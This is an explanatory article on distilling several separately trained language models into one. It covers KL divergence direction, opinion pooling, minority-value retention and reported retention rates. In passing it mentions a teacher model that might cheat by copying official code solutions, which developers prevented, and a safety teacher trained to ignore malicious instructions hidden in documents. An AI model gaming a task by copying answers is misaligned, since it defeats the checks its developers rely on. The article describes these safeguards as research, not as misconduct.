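# What is lost when many differently aligned models are distilled into one

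## Why separately trained models are combined, and what could be lost

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a program draws one of them. The model is therefore a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability, given the input. Developers often train several policies separately, each towards its own goal, and then build a single model from them. We call the separately trained models component models, and we use retention to mean the share of a component model's distinctive behaviour that the combined model still shows.

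Developers have so far mostly combined skills, such as mathematics and programming, where each component can be right about its own subject. Values are harder to combine because components with different values can give incompatible answers to the same question, and the combined model may keep only one of those answers.

### How one base model becomes several policies

Component models usually start as copies of one base model, a network trained to predict text from a very large corpus. The copies begin with the same parameters (the numbers that determine the network's output) and so the same policy. Alignment training then changes each copy's policy. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's parameters to make responses like a set of examples more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes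 high-scoring responses more probable. Different examples or scoring rules produce different policies, even in copies with the same factual knowledge.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a scoring rule that illustrates the mechanism. When training Beam, a model released in November 2026, the American company Reflection gave 1 point for a correct answer to a factual question, half a point for declining to answer and nothing for a wrong answer. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns 0.5, so training pushes it towards admitting that it does not know. Under a rule that rewards only correct answers, guessing still earns 0.3 but declining earns nothing, so an identical copy learns to guess. Reflection trained two experts for Beam, one for reasoning and multi-step tool use and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation.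 Only the second was trained to decline. On a benchmark of factual questions that penalises wrong answers, the first scored 0.2 and the second 10.7. Much of that gap presumably comes from the second expert's greater tendency to decline when unsure rather than from a difference in knowledge.

Values can diverge in the same way. For example, two copies of one base model might be trained with different scoring rules, one reflecting the judgement of people who put family duty first and the other that of people who put individual choice first. The two copies would then come to give different advice to a user who asks whether he should bring his ailing mother to live with him. His question is a contested prompt, meaning one that the component models answer differently because their values differ.

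### Distillation, weight merging and several rewards

In distillation, one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. In the older form, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token by how likely the teacher itself would have been to produce it. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists further choices for developers who use several teachers: which teacher is relevant, how much weight it gets, and what happens when teachers conflict.

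Weight merging computes the parameters of one model directly from those of several, without further training. The simplest method averages them position by position. The models must have the same architecture and, in practice, a common base, because otherwise the parameter at a given position plays a different role in each network. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) presents a more elaborate method that uses a few hundred of the specialists' own answers to calculate, for each layer, the parameters that best match every specialist. The merged model was more accurate on average than either of its sources. That result concerns skills, and the average can rise even when the merged model loses a particular behaviour.

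Reinforcement learning on several rewards combines the goals before training instead of combining the models afterwards. One model writes responses, several rules score them, and the developer usually adds the scores into a weighted total. *GLM-5* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Zhipu trained its GLM-5 model this way for basic correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular kinds of task. This method doesn't require a separate model for each goal, so the preferences behind a reward are what can be lost.

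### What developers combined in 2026

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the current pattern to January 2026 and to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Its developers wanted to avoid what they call the see-saw effect, in which training that improves one skill makes others worse. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes their three-stage remedy: a shared round of fine-tuning, then separate reinforcement learning for each domain, then on-policy distillation of the resulting teachers into one student.

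Other developers adopted the same method to solve somewhat different problems. NVIDIA first trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on all its tasks at once. As the number of tasks grew, each domain contributed only a few samples to any batch, which diluted what the model could learn from it. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company therefore trained more than ten specialised teachers and distilled them in two rounds. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had used a mixed stage of reinforcement learning in its previous model, but for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) it replaced that stage entirely with distillation, also from more than ten teachers. Zhipu trained GLM-5 with successive stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic work (multi-step tasks with tools) and general use, and the later stages could erode what the earlier ones had taught. It therefore added a final round of distillation that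 used checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from earlier stages as teachers.

The see-saw does not always occur, though. Zhipu's developers also trained GLM-5 on mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools in one mixed run, and they observed "stable and significant gains in each domain". This may be because similar goals conflict less.

Lambert and Timbers point out that separate training also has an organisational benefit, because teams can train specialists in parallel, each using a procedure it already understands. One reason developers don't keep the specialists separate afterwards is their combined size. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, so ten experts of that size would have 16 trillion. According to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the teachers are usually the same size as the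 student and are checkpoints of the same base model, each trained further in a single domain.

Multi-teacher distillation is common but not universal. In June 2026, Lambert and Timbers found no mention of it for Kimi K2.5. They report that MAI-Thinking-1's developers instead trained three specialists, fine-tuned one model on text the specialists generated, and then did more reinforcement learning. Multi-teacher distillation has since spread to NVIDIA's next release (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026), Beam, and the four-teacher engineering model in *Micius-Flash* (2026).

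| Source | Teachers chosen for a skill | Teachers chosen for conduct |
|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning | safety alignment |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | mathematics, coding, agentic work, instruction following and others | none named |
| *GLM-5* | checkpoints from earlier stages, including reasoning | the checkpoint from general training, in part |
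| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | software engineering, office work, search, terminal use, science and others | chat, agentic safety |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | tool use with images, reasoning about images, reasoning about video | alignment |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | one agentic expert | one alignment expert |

These teachers differ mainly in skill, and even the entries in the last column don't represent opposing moral views. For example, NVIDIA's agentic safety teacher learned to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents, and a program can check whether a model ignored them. None of these developers describes training two teachers to disagree about a moral or political question.

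Most of them also avoid disagreement by the way they assign prompts. In Micius-Flash, only one assigned teacher scores each piece of student text. Reflection sent every mathematics and coding task to Beam's agentic expert and every safety and conversation task to the alignment expert. It chose between the two at random only for a few kinds of task, such as instruction following. Skills can be divided this way because a coding prompt has an obvious specialist, but the question about the ailing mother does not. Every component model has an answer to it, so a developer who combines models with different values has to settle a conflict that the 2026 systems mostly do not face.

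### Five models and one dissenter

Suppose a developer trains five component models from one base, each on the judgements of a different community, and gives all five the same contested prompt. Four favour answer A and one favours answer B. In the example of the mother, A might be that the son should look for good professional care and keep his own household, and B that he should take her in because he owes it to her. B is a minority-value behaviour, meaning a response to a contested prompt that few component models, or few of the people whose preferences were used, favour.

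"Few" can refer to the number of models, as when one in five favours B, or to their weight in training. DeepSeek's objective multiplies each expert's contribution by a number that typically reflects the expert's importance. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA fixed the shares at 30% for the alignment teacher, 20% for each of three others, and 10% for a copy of the student. If a developer gave the dissenting model 60% of the weight, B would have the majority of the weight even though only one model favoured it. B can also be a minority because it has a low probability in the outputs. If all five models gave B once in every twenty answers, no model would favour it, and no weighting of the five would change its frequency.

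In real systems too, a behaviour can be a minority in one of these three senses but not in another. Refusals to help build a weapon are rare across all of a model's conversations but almost certain on the prompts that call for them. Beam's alignment expert is one of two teachers, but it has all the weight on safety prompts. A finding that "minority behaviour" survives or disappears therefore means little unless we know which sense the experimenters measured.

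### Three ways for one model to keep both answers

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a single model can be pluralistic. Keeping B in the combined model would mean something different under each.

A model is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each response as often as some reference population does. If each of the five component models always gives its favoured answer and all count equally, the combined model should answer A in 80% of cases and B in 20%. Someone who asks once still sees only one answer. The developer must also choose the population, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that a harmful opinion that is common enough in it will be common in the outputs too. A model can also match the population overall while misrepresenting the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani,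 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which one group chooses an option 80% of the time and another group of equal size chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' rates gets both badly wrong, but its overall figure of 50% is still correct.

Steerable pluralism means that the model faithfully reflects a given perspective when the input specifies it. The combined model might answer A by default and B when the son explains that in his family children care for their parents. DeepSeek-V4 already does something similar for reasoning effort rather than values. Its developers trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, and the conversation format selects among them, with an added instruction for the highest setting. But a user who does not know that B is available will not ask for it. A behaviour can also remain in the parameters but be hard to elicit. When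 Reflection tested Beam on reasoning problems set inside ordinary conversation, the model sometimes did not respond to small changes to the prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before it showed the behaviour associated with the alignment expert.

The remaining form is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions the public considers acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers in one response, so the son would read the cases for both A and B. This requires a long answer and a decision about which views are reasonable, and a poor decision produces false balance. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to answer this way. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, kept a separate model for each community and used another model to summarise their outputs.

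Keeping the models separate also provides a baseline for measuring what the combined model retains. This baseline, called a routed reference, leaves the component models unchanged and sends each prompt to the right one. If the routing is correct, it preserves everything the component models do, so anything it does that the combined model doesn't was lost in combining.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a model that always answers A unless the user asks for B can still give B on request, but it has lost the proportion of unprompted answers that were B.

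### Losses that developers want

Some behaviours that only one teacher has ought to disappear. Reflection trained Beam's alignment expert partly on tasks in which it had to question a simulated user who withheld information, and the expert began asking needless follow-up questions in unrelated conversations. The developers added penalties to suppress the habit. If they had missed it, only one of the two teachers would have had it, and the student would have been better without it. NVIDIA deleted later versions of the code from its software teacher's practice environment so that the model could not copy the official solution. A teacher that had learned to cheat in this way would also have had a minority behaviour worth losing. Some researchers merge models to dilute a bias that only one of them has.

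Combining models can also cause losses that nobody would choose. A single safety teacher among ten coding and mathematics teachers is outnumbered, even though its refusals are the reason for including it. The one model in five that advises the son to take his mother in may reflect the views of a community that uses the product as much as anyone else does. Averaging and imitation treat its answer the same way as a bad habit, because B enters the calculation only as probabilities or parameters that most of the other components do not share. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may rule out some perspectives, such as hate speech, though they note that this choice can be subjective. Developers who rule out a perspective have still made a choice they can defend, but when B is lost because four models outnumbered one, there may have been no decision to remove it.

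## Which teacher behaviours the distillation objective rewards a student for keeping

Distillation adjusts a student's parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. If only one in five of the teacher's component models favours answer B, whether the student keeps giving B depends first on how much the loss rises when it stops. Developers mostly use either forward KL or reverse KL as the loss, and the size of this rise differs sharply between them.

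### Forward and reverse KL

Both are versions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write T(v) for the probability that the teacher gives to an output v, and S(v) for the student's probability. Then

forward KL = KL(T‖S) = Σ T(v) log [T(v) / S(v)]

reverse KL = KL(S‖T) = Σ S(v) log [S(v) / T(v)]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. For a language model, v is normally the next token, and the training program repeats the calculation at each position in a text. Both measures are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly and positive otherwise. Forward KL averages over the teacher's outputs, so it rises when the student neglects something the teacher does. Reverse KL averages over the student's outputs, and an answer that the student never gives adds nothing to the sum.

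Suppose a teacher answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the student gives B only once in a thousand answers. With natural logarithms, forward KL is 0.88 and reverse KL is 0.22. As the student's rate for B approaches zero, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL hardly rises. If the student instead gives some third answer 10% of the time and the teacher gives it once in 100,000, reverse KL is larger, at about 0.83 compared with about 0.11 for forward KL.

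Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. A mode is a peak in the teacher's probabilities, such as one of several distinct answers. The usual rule of thumb is that forward KL keeps a teacher's rarer behaviours and reverse KL drops them.

The direction of the KL is a separate choice from whether the teacher or the student writes the training text. Developers usually combine forward KL with teacher-written text, and reverse KL with student-written text, as in on-policy distillation. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained students with all four combinations, so their results can separate the effects of the two choices.

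### What a student learns from five teachers at once

Suppose first that the student is unrestricted, meaning that it can represent any set of probabilities and training finds the best one. The teachers are P₁ to P₅, with weights w₁ to w₅ that add up to one, and the developer minimises the weighted sum of the five divergences.

For forward KL, *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) restates a classical identity:

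Σ wᵢ KL(Pᵢ‖S) = Σ wᵢ KL(Pᵢ‖M) + KL(M‖S), where M(v) = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(v)

The first term on the right measures how much the teachers disagree and does not depend on the student. The other term is zero only when the student equals M. An unrestricted student therefore learns M, the arithmetic mixture, or weighted average, of the teachers' probabilities.

For reverse KL, each divergence contains the logarithm of one teacher's probability, and a weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a weighted product. This gives

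Σ wᵢ KL(S‖Pᵢ) = KL(S‖G) − log Z, where G(v) = P₁(v)^w₁ × … × P₅(v)^w₅ / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in G add up to one. The student now learns G, the normalised geometric mean. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) derives this result for on-policy distillation with several teachers, and its training program computes G and compares the student with it.

Statisticians have used both averages since at least the 1980s to combine experts' forecasts. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) gives their traditional names, the linear and logarithmic opinion pools. Some works, including *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), use "forward" and "reverse" the other way round, so it helps to check each work's definitions.

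The table applies both averages to five equally weighted models that choose between A and B.

| Probability of B in each of four models | Probability of B in the fifth | B under the arithmetic mixture | B under the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 26% | 21% |
| 1% | 99% | 21% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 20% | 2% |
| 40% | 99.9% | 52% | 74% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the top three rows, the models disagree in the same way but with growing confidence. B's probability approaches its share of the weight, 20%, under the mixture, but falls almost to zero under the geometric mean. If every model gives its preferred answer with probability c, and the models favouring B have total weight w, then the odds of B against A under the geometric mean are [c / (1 − c)] raised to the power 2w − 1. When w is below one half, the exponent is negative, so the odds fall towards zero as c approaches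 one. With very confident teachers, reverse KL therefore comes close to a weighted majority vote that gives all the probability to the winning answer. This matters for alignment because developers often train models to be consistent on the questions they consider important.

If a developer replaces one model with several identical copies and divides its weight among them, neither average changes, because only the total weight counts. (A teacher's effective weight also depends on how many tokens it scores.)

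The fourth row shows that the geometric mean does not always work against a minority, since one nearly certain model outweighs four with weak preferences. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives a similar example with two forecasters. One gives an event a probability of 0.1% and the other 50%. Their geometric mean is about 3%, whereas the arithmetic mean would be 25%, because a probability close to zero works almost like a veto in the geometric mean. In the last row, all five models agree that B should be rare, and both averages leave it unchanged.

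The geometric mean also favours compromises. Suppose a third answer, C, is to pay a carer to visit the mother in her own home. Each model gives its favourite 90%, C 9% and the rival answer 1%. The mixture gives B 19% and C 9%. The geometric mean gives B 5% and C 19%, because C is the only answer to which every model gives more than 1%. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) says more generally that linear pooling tends to preserve disagreement, while logarithmic pooling emphasises consensus. Some developers want that emphasis. *DemoPSD* (2026), a method in which a model learns partly from a better-informed copy of itself, deliberately uses a geometric target. One reason the paper gives is that an arithmetic mixture of two different peaks can be too diffuse to train on.

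These calculations apply when all the teachers influence the same prompt, which most of the 2026 systems avoid. They would still apply if a system picked a teacher at random for each contested prompt, because the expected loss over many similar prompts is the same weighted sum.

The table also treats a single token, such as an opening "yes" or "no", as settling the answer. In longer answers, the result depends on whether the teachers or the student write the text. If the teachers write complete answers and the student trains on them with equal weight, about a fifth of the answers argue for B from start to finish. If the student writes and all five teachers score every token, four fifths of the weight comes from models that favour A, even halfway through an argument for B. Those models may continue the argument, but if they put high probability on a "however" that leads back to A, the student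 may learn to begin with B and then switch to A.

### A student that can represent only one of the answers

A student that matches the arithmetic mixture gives each answer as often as the weighted teachers do, so it has lost nothing in the distributional sense. The loss of B must therefore come from something else, possibly geometric pooling. Limited capacity is another possible cause, because a student too small to copy everything has to leave something out.

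*CoDMD* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an extreme case to explain why compressed video generators produce monotonous clips. The target is a mixture of several behaviours that do not overlap, so each output can come from only one of them, and the student can copy exactly one behaviour. If it copies behaviour j, it produces an output v with probability Pⱼ(v), while the mixture produces v with probability wⱼPⱼ(v), where wⱼ is the weight of behaviour j in the mixture. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1/wⱼ for every output the student produces, so the reverse KL is −log wⱼ.

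If behaviour A has a weight of 80% and behaviour B has 20%, a student that copies only A has a loss of 0.22, and one that copies only B has a loss of 1.61. Training that finds the minimum therefore produces a student that never copies B, even though B has 20% of the weight. The loss for copying only A would be the same if that 20% were split among fifty behaviours, because the sum includes only the behaviours the student keeps.

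Which behaviour wins also depends on how well the student can copy it. Zhang and colleagues add that if the student copies behaviour j imperfectly, the total loss is the error of the copy plus −log wⱼ. In the example, B would win if the error of the student's copy of A exceeded that of its copy of B by more than log 4, or about 1.39. A minority behaviour can therefore displace a majority behaviour that is harder to imitate.

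The derivation requires comparing the student with the mixture itself, which happens when a developer averages the teachers' probabilities before computing the divergence or when a single teacher already gives both answers. If the developer instead compared the student with each teacher separately, and the teachers' behaviours never overlapped, every output would have probability zero under at least one teacher, so the geometric mean of their distributions would not exist.

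In this case, forward KL pushes the student to cover both answers, because it is infinite for any student that assigns zero probability to either one. A student without the capacity to model both accurately will also put some probability on outputs that no teacher would produce.

One contested prompt is unlikely to exhaust a large model's capacity. In the 2026 systems the student is usually as large as its teachers, and an 80/20 split between two opening words is easy to represent. Capacity becomes a problem when the student must learn many such splits, each for a different context. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, demonstrated this by training a very small artificial model to learn separate next-token probabilities for varying numbers of contexts. Forward and reverse KL gave almost the same result when there were few contexts, but different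 results when there were too many for the model to fit.

### Behaviours the student almost never produces

A student can also have enough capacity for a behaviour and still not learn it, because training sends almost no signal about it. Training works by changing the student's logits, the scores that a final step converts into probabilities. Piskorz and colleagues derive how fast the loss changes with the logit of a token v:

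forward KL: S(v) − T(v)

reverse KL: S(v) × (log [S(v) / T(v)] − KL(S‖T))

If the student almost never produces v, the reverse-KL slope is close to zero even when the teacher produces v constantly, because S(v) multiplies the rest of the expression. Under forward KL, the slope is close to −T(v), so the more often the teacher produces v, the more strongly the loss pushes the student toward it. *Janus-MOPD* (2026) obtains the same S(v) factor for on-policy distillation with several teachers.

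Many training programs make the problem worse by using the teacher's probability for only the token the student wrote. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) prove in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* that this can require substantially more samples than using the teacher's probabilities for all tokens. Text written by the teacher doesn't have this weakness, because the teacher's choices show preferences that can go unobserved when it scores only the student's choices.

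Piskorz and colleagues tested the effect with a stylistic habit. They instructed the teacher, Alibaba's small open model Qwen2.5-3B, to reason only in Spanish. The student, the 1.5-billion-parameter version, trained on science questions and never saw the instruction. The researchers combined both directions of KL with both sources of text, at two learning rates. GPT-5 then judged whether each of 1,000 responses per condition was mainly in Spanish.

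The student largely kept to English only when it trained with reverse KL on text it wrote itself. It switched almost completely to Spanish when it trained with reverse KL on the teacher's Spanish text, or with forward KL on either the teacher's text or its own. The researchers' explanation is that a teacher shown the beginning of an English answer still gives English continuations a good probability, and a student trained with reverse KL can match those without ever producing Spanish. The contrast is stark, but they ran each condition only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

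*ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a larger experiment, using a behaviour whose frequency the researchers controlled. They asked models to score eight items and return the scores as a list, and trained teachers to stop after the seventh item in about a fifth of cases. Before distillation, the students made this error in at most one of 808 samples. All students then trained on text they wrote themselves, for 42 steps of 128 prompts each, and only the direction of the KL divergence differed.

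Forward KL raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points across four families of models, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points in each. The results were similar when the teacher's error was repeating an item's identifier or one of two mistakes in database queries. The difference also held whether the teacher made its error in 2% of samples or in 78%. When the teacher errs 20% of the time and the student 0.07%, the formulas predict that the initial push toward the error is about fifty times weaker under reverse KL than under forward KL.

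Li and colleagues then tested whether that weakness was the cause. They first gave the student the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so that it could learn about the error without first producing it by chance. Reverse KL still transferred almost nothing in 42 steps. Next they enlarged the reverse-KL update to the size of the forward-KL update, but only at the point where the student either ends the list or continues it. The error now transferred in every run on both pairs of models they tried. This is stronger evidence than the Spanish experiment because it changes the suspected cause and leaves the rest of the training alone.

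The same study found limits to the effect. When Qwen3 students trained for 210 steps instead of 42, three of eight runs with ordinary reverse KL ended up making the error as often as the teacher, while the others stayed near zero. All five runs that used the whole vocabulary acquired it. Reverse KL had delayed the error, and whether it appeared depended partly on chance. Llama students acquired it less often, for reasons the study did not establish.

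A low starting rate of the error was enough to remove the delay. Qwen3 students that already made the error in 0.11% of samples reached at least half the teacher's rate within the original 42 steps. For another model, the threshold was between 0.09% and 0.33%. A student could also learn a rare behaviour while learning a common one. The researchers prepared a student that never stopped early but often continued past the end of the list. Correcting this frequent mistake with reverse KL also taught the student to stop early in 9% of samples.

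Neither experiment tested values, and Li and colleagues say they don't know whether a rare beneficial behaviour would be delayed in the same way. If the threshold is roughly similar for advice, the delay may not much affect answers to the son's question, since a model that has read widely would presumably answer "take your mother in" more often than once in a few hundred times. A behaviour that one component learned from scratch would be at greater risk. The risk also depends on the student's starting point, since a student that begins as a copy of a model trained firmly towards A may give B far less often than the common base model did.

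### How far the rule of thumb holds

The rule that reverse KL drops modes and forward KL keeps them applies when the student cannot match the teacher or starts far from it. With one teacher and an unrestricted student, both measures reach their minimum when the student copies the teacher exactly. Zucchet and Linderman also show that the two produce nearly the same updates when the student is already close to the teacher.

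Several groups have compared students with their teachers using entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few tokens and high when it spreads it widely. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter model into a smaller one with reverse KL and compared the two on competition mathematics. The teacher had high entropy at 18.5% of tokens, the student at only 6.8%. High-entropy tokens often occur where several lines of reasoning are possible.

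Zucchet and Linderman tested whether reverse KL or student-written text was responsible for this kind of narrowing. They distilled three sizes of teacher into a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems, with every combination of text source and KL direction. Although they trained one student per setting, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it for every teacher and both sources of text. Student-written text raised entropy slightly, with an effect a third to a half the size of the effect of KL direction.

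Reverse KL can even make a student more confident than its teacher. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (Luong, Tran and Chen, 2026) reports that students trained with reverse KL had an average confidence of 0.91, which was higher than the teacher's, while students trained with forward KL averaged 0.75. The reverse KL students' responses also contained a smaller share of distinct word pairs (0.600 against 0.755), although the two groups scored almost the same on another measure of diversity.

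Luong and colleagues trace the overconfidence to a shortcut. Part of the reverse KL is the mismatch among the less likely tokens, multiplied by the student's total probability for those tokens. The student can therefore reduce the loss by making its top token more probable, without correcting the mismatch, even after that token has reached the teacher's probability. If A is the top answer at 80%, a student that cannot match the remaining probabilities exactly may end up with A well above 80% and B correspondingly lower.

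So the rule describes the general tendency correctly, but high entropy doesn't show that the student has kept B. Zucchet and Linderman prove that at the optimum of forward KL, the student's entropy exceeds the teacher's by exactly the divergence that remains, on average. The excess therefore measures how far the student fails to match the teacher. Some of the additional probability may fall on B, and some on text that no teacher would write. Their artificial model also broke the rule for reverse KL, which raised entropy when the task was much too hard for the student, though this did not happen on average in any of their experiments with real language models.

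Counting correct solutions gives more direct evidence. Piskorz and colleagues trained students on arithmetic puzzles and gave them ten attempts at each. When students wrote their own training text, both directions of KL gave similar accuracy on a single attempt, but students trained with forward KL solved clearly more puzzles within ten. They had kept a wider range of useful solutions, which entropy alone could not have shown. This result still concerns skill on puzzles with checkable answers, which contested advice lacks.

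Forward KL can also fail to transfer a behaviour. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the teacher sometimes replaced an item's identifier with a particular wrong one that was ten tokens long. Students trained with forward KL learned to depart from the correct identifier but did not learn the teacher's replacement. When the student writes the text, forward KL can correct it only in the situations it reaches, and in another task students seldom reached the point where the teacher's error could occur. A dissenting view that takes a paragraph to develop may be harder to transfer than one expressed in a single word.

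Liu and colleagues identify a different problem, which switching to forward KL does not solve. They construct a case with two candidate students, one nearly perfect and one bad. The bad student often enters a situation that the good one would almost never reach but would handle terribly. If training starts with the bad student and compares both on text the bad student writes, the good student looks worse, so further training keeps the bad one. They prove this for common losses based on forward KL, reverse KL and mixtures of the two. Their solution is to give less weight to situations that the candidate would rarely enter itself. They also prove that a student can minimise reverse KL at the best possible rate from teacher-written text alone, so developers who choose reverse KL do not need student-written text.

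Developers can also add some forward KL to a reverse KL objective. In Li and colleagues' experiments, 5% forward KL was enough to transfer the teacher's error to a Qwen3 student, and presumably it would also help transfer a behaviour worth keeping. Jin and colleagues add forward KL only at tokens where the teacher's entropy is high. With eight attempts per problem, their students solved between 1.4 and 5.1 percentage points more mathematics problems than students trained by earlier on-policy methods. But their method responds to a single teacher's uncertainty, and teachers that disagree about values may each be quite certain. In the example with two answers, a component model that gives its own answer 90% of the time has entropy below the threshold Jin and colleagues used, so the student would train on reverse KL alone.

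## How much of several teachers one student retains in practice

Several groups have distilled multiple teachers into one student with nearly the same algorithm, yet they report retention rates from 30% to 99%. All of them measured retention of skills, usually as the share of each teacher's benchmark gains from specialised training that the student acquired. A student that scores no better than before distillation has retained 0%, and one that matches the teacher has retained 100%.

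### The algorithm step by step

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, set out the method that Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2-Flash, multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD for short). Its first two stages, shared fine-tuning and separate reinforcement learning for each domain, produce the teachers. In the third stage, the student starts as one more copy of the fine-tuned model and learns by repeating five steps:

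1. The training program draws a batch of prompts from all the domains.
2. The student writes a response to each prompt.
3. The program sends each response to the teacher for that prompt's domain.
4. The teacher scores every token of the response.
5. The program updates the student to reduce the reverse KL, the mismatch averaged over the student's own outputs.

Most implementations assign whole prompts by domain label in this way, as *MOPD-Router* (2026) notes. In the simplest version, the score of the token y at position t is

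score = log T(y) − log S(y)

where T and S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for that token. If the teacher gives a token 40% and the student gives it 20%, the score is +0.69 and the update makes the token more probable. If the teacher gives it only 5%, the score is −1.39 and the token becomes less probable.

Ordinary reinforcement learning usually gives one score to a whole response, so scoring every token provides more training signal per sample. Ma and colleagues' student reached its teacher's level on instruction following after about 25,000 samples, while reinforcement learning on mixed domains needed at least 150,000 to come close.

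Ma and colleagues tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter model with teachers for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. The student retained between 91% and 95% of each teacher's improvement. Reinforcement learning on mixed domains retained 88% on average, and averaging the teachers' parameters retained 33%. In MiMo-V2-Flash itself, the student matched or beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks. The largest shortfall was on a test of following detailed instructions, where it kept about 84% of the improvement. In a second round on the smaller model, the researchers trained new mathematics and instruction-following teachers from the finished student and distilled those, which raised average retention to 99% of the original teachers' improvement.

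### A student that kept only a third

Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, obtained a much lower figure with the same three stages. They used a 3-billion-parameter model, SmolLM3-3B, and teachers for mathematics, code and instruction following. Every prompt carried a correct domain label, so the program never chose the wrong teacher. Their routed reference, which sent each test question to the right teacher, averaged 32.35 points on six benchmarks. The student started at 25.67 and finished at 28.05, so it retained

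(28.05 − 25.67) / (32.35 − 25.67) = 35.6%

The researchers also distilled each teacher into a separate student. These three students averaged 31.55 points, or 88% retention. The teachers and the loss function were therefore good enough, and most of the drop in performance came from putting all three skills into one model.

The table gives the scores by domain and the retention calculated from them. The last two columns are for a student trained with the corrections explained below.

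| Domain | Student at the start | Teacher | Plain method | Retained | With corrections | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.95 | 24.24 | 21.26 | 53% | 22.42 | 71% |
| Code | 17.60 | 21.73 | 19.26 | 40% | 21.73 | 100% |
| Instruction following | 41.46 | 51.08 | 43.64 | 23% | 49.58 | 84% |
| Average | 25.67 | 32.35 | 28.05 | 36% | 31.24 | 83% |

Instruction following lost most. It was also the first skill to stop improving, and it got worse for part of the training.

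An obvious suspect was disagreement between the teachers. The three domains share connecting words, formatting and patterns of reasoning, so teachers that prefer different tokens in these places could pull the student in different directions. To test this, Gao and colleagues had all three teachers score every token the student wrote, and defined the disagreement at position t as

c = max log P(y) − min log P(y)

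where P(y) is the probability that a teacher gives to the student's token, and the maximum and minimum are taken over the three teachers. The unit is the nat. A disagreement of 1 nat means that one teacher considers the token about 2.7 times as probable as another does.

The teachers' disagreement averaged 0.126 nat, and only 0.62% of tokens exceeded 1 nat. Removing the most disputed 1%, 5% or 20% of tokens from the training signal lowered the student's average score by 0.52, 0.73 and 0.75 points, respectively. The researchers also tried replacing the assigned teacher's probabilities with a geometric average of all three teachers' wherever the disagreement was 1 nat or less, which lowered the score by 0.83 points. They concluded that disagreement was unlikely to be the main cause.

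The conclusion is reasonable for these three skills, but a low average can hide important disagreements. On instruction following, disagreement exceeded 1 nat on 3.9% of tokens, or about 16 tokens in an average answer of 409. A single word, such as an opening "yes" or "no", can change the advice. The measure also covers only tokens that the student wrote, so it misses any answer that one teacher favours but the student never begins.

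### Short answers and lost influence

Gao and colleagues traced the loss to how the training program averaged its signal. The program gave every token equal weight, so a domain's influence depended on the number of its prompts multiplied by the length of its answers. Instruction following supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens that determined the updates, because its answers were about 25 times shorter than those in mathematics and code, which ran to roughly 10,500 tokens. Adding instruction-following prompts was impractical, since equal influence would have required about 34 times as many.

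The researchers made three corrections. The first weights each domain's loss as if each of the three domains supplied an equal share of the tokens. An instruction-following token then counts about 33 times as much as before, and a mathematics or code token about 0.7 times as much. This raised the average score by 1.17 points, and almost all of the gain came from instruction following.

The student catches up with some teachers sooner than with others, so equal shares don't remain the best choice. The second correction moves weight towards the domain where the student is still furthest from its teacher, and it added 0.72 points. Training collapsed at step 74 under the opposite rule, which gave more weight to domains the student had nearly learned.

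The third correction updates outdated probabilities. To save time, the program generates a large batch of responses and updates the student several times from it. After the first update, the probabilities recorded for the student no longer match those of the current student. Recalculating them before each update added 0.81 points and took no measurable extra time.

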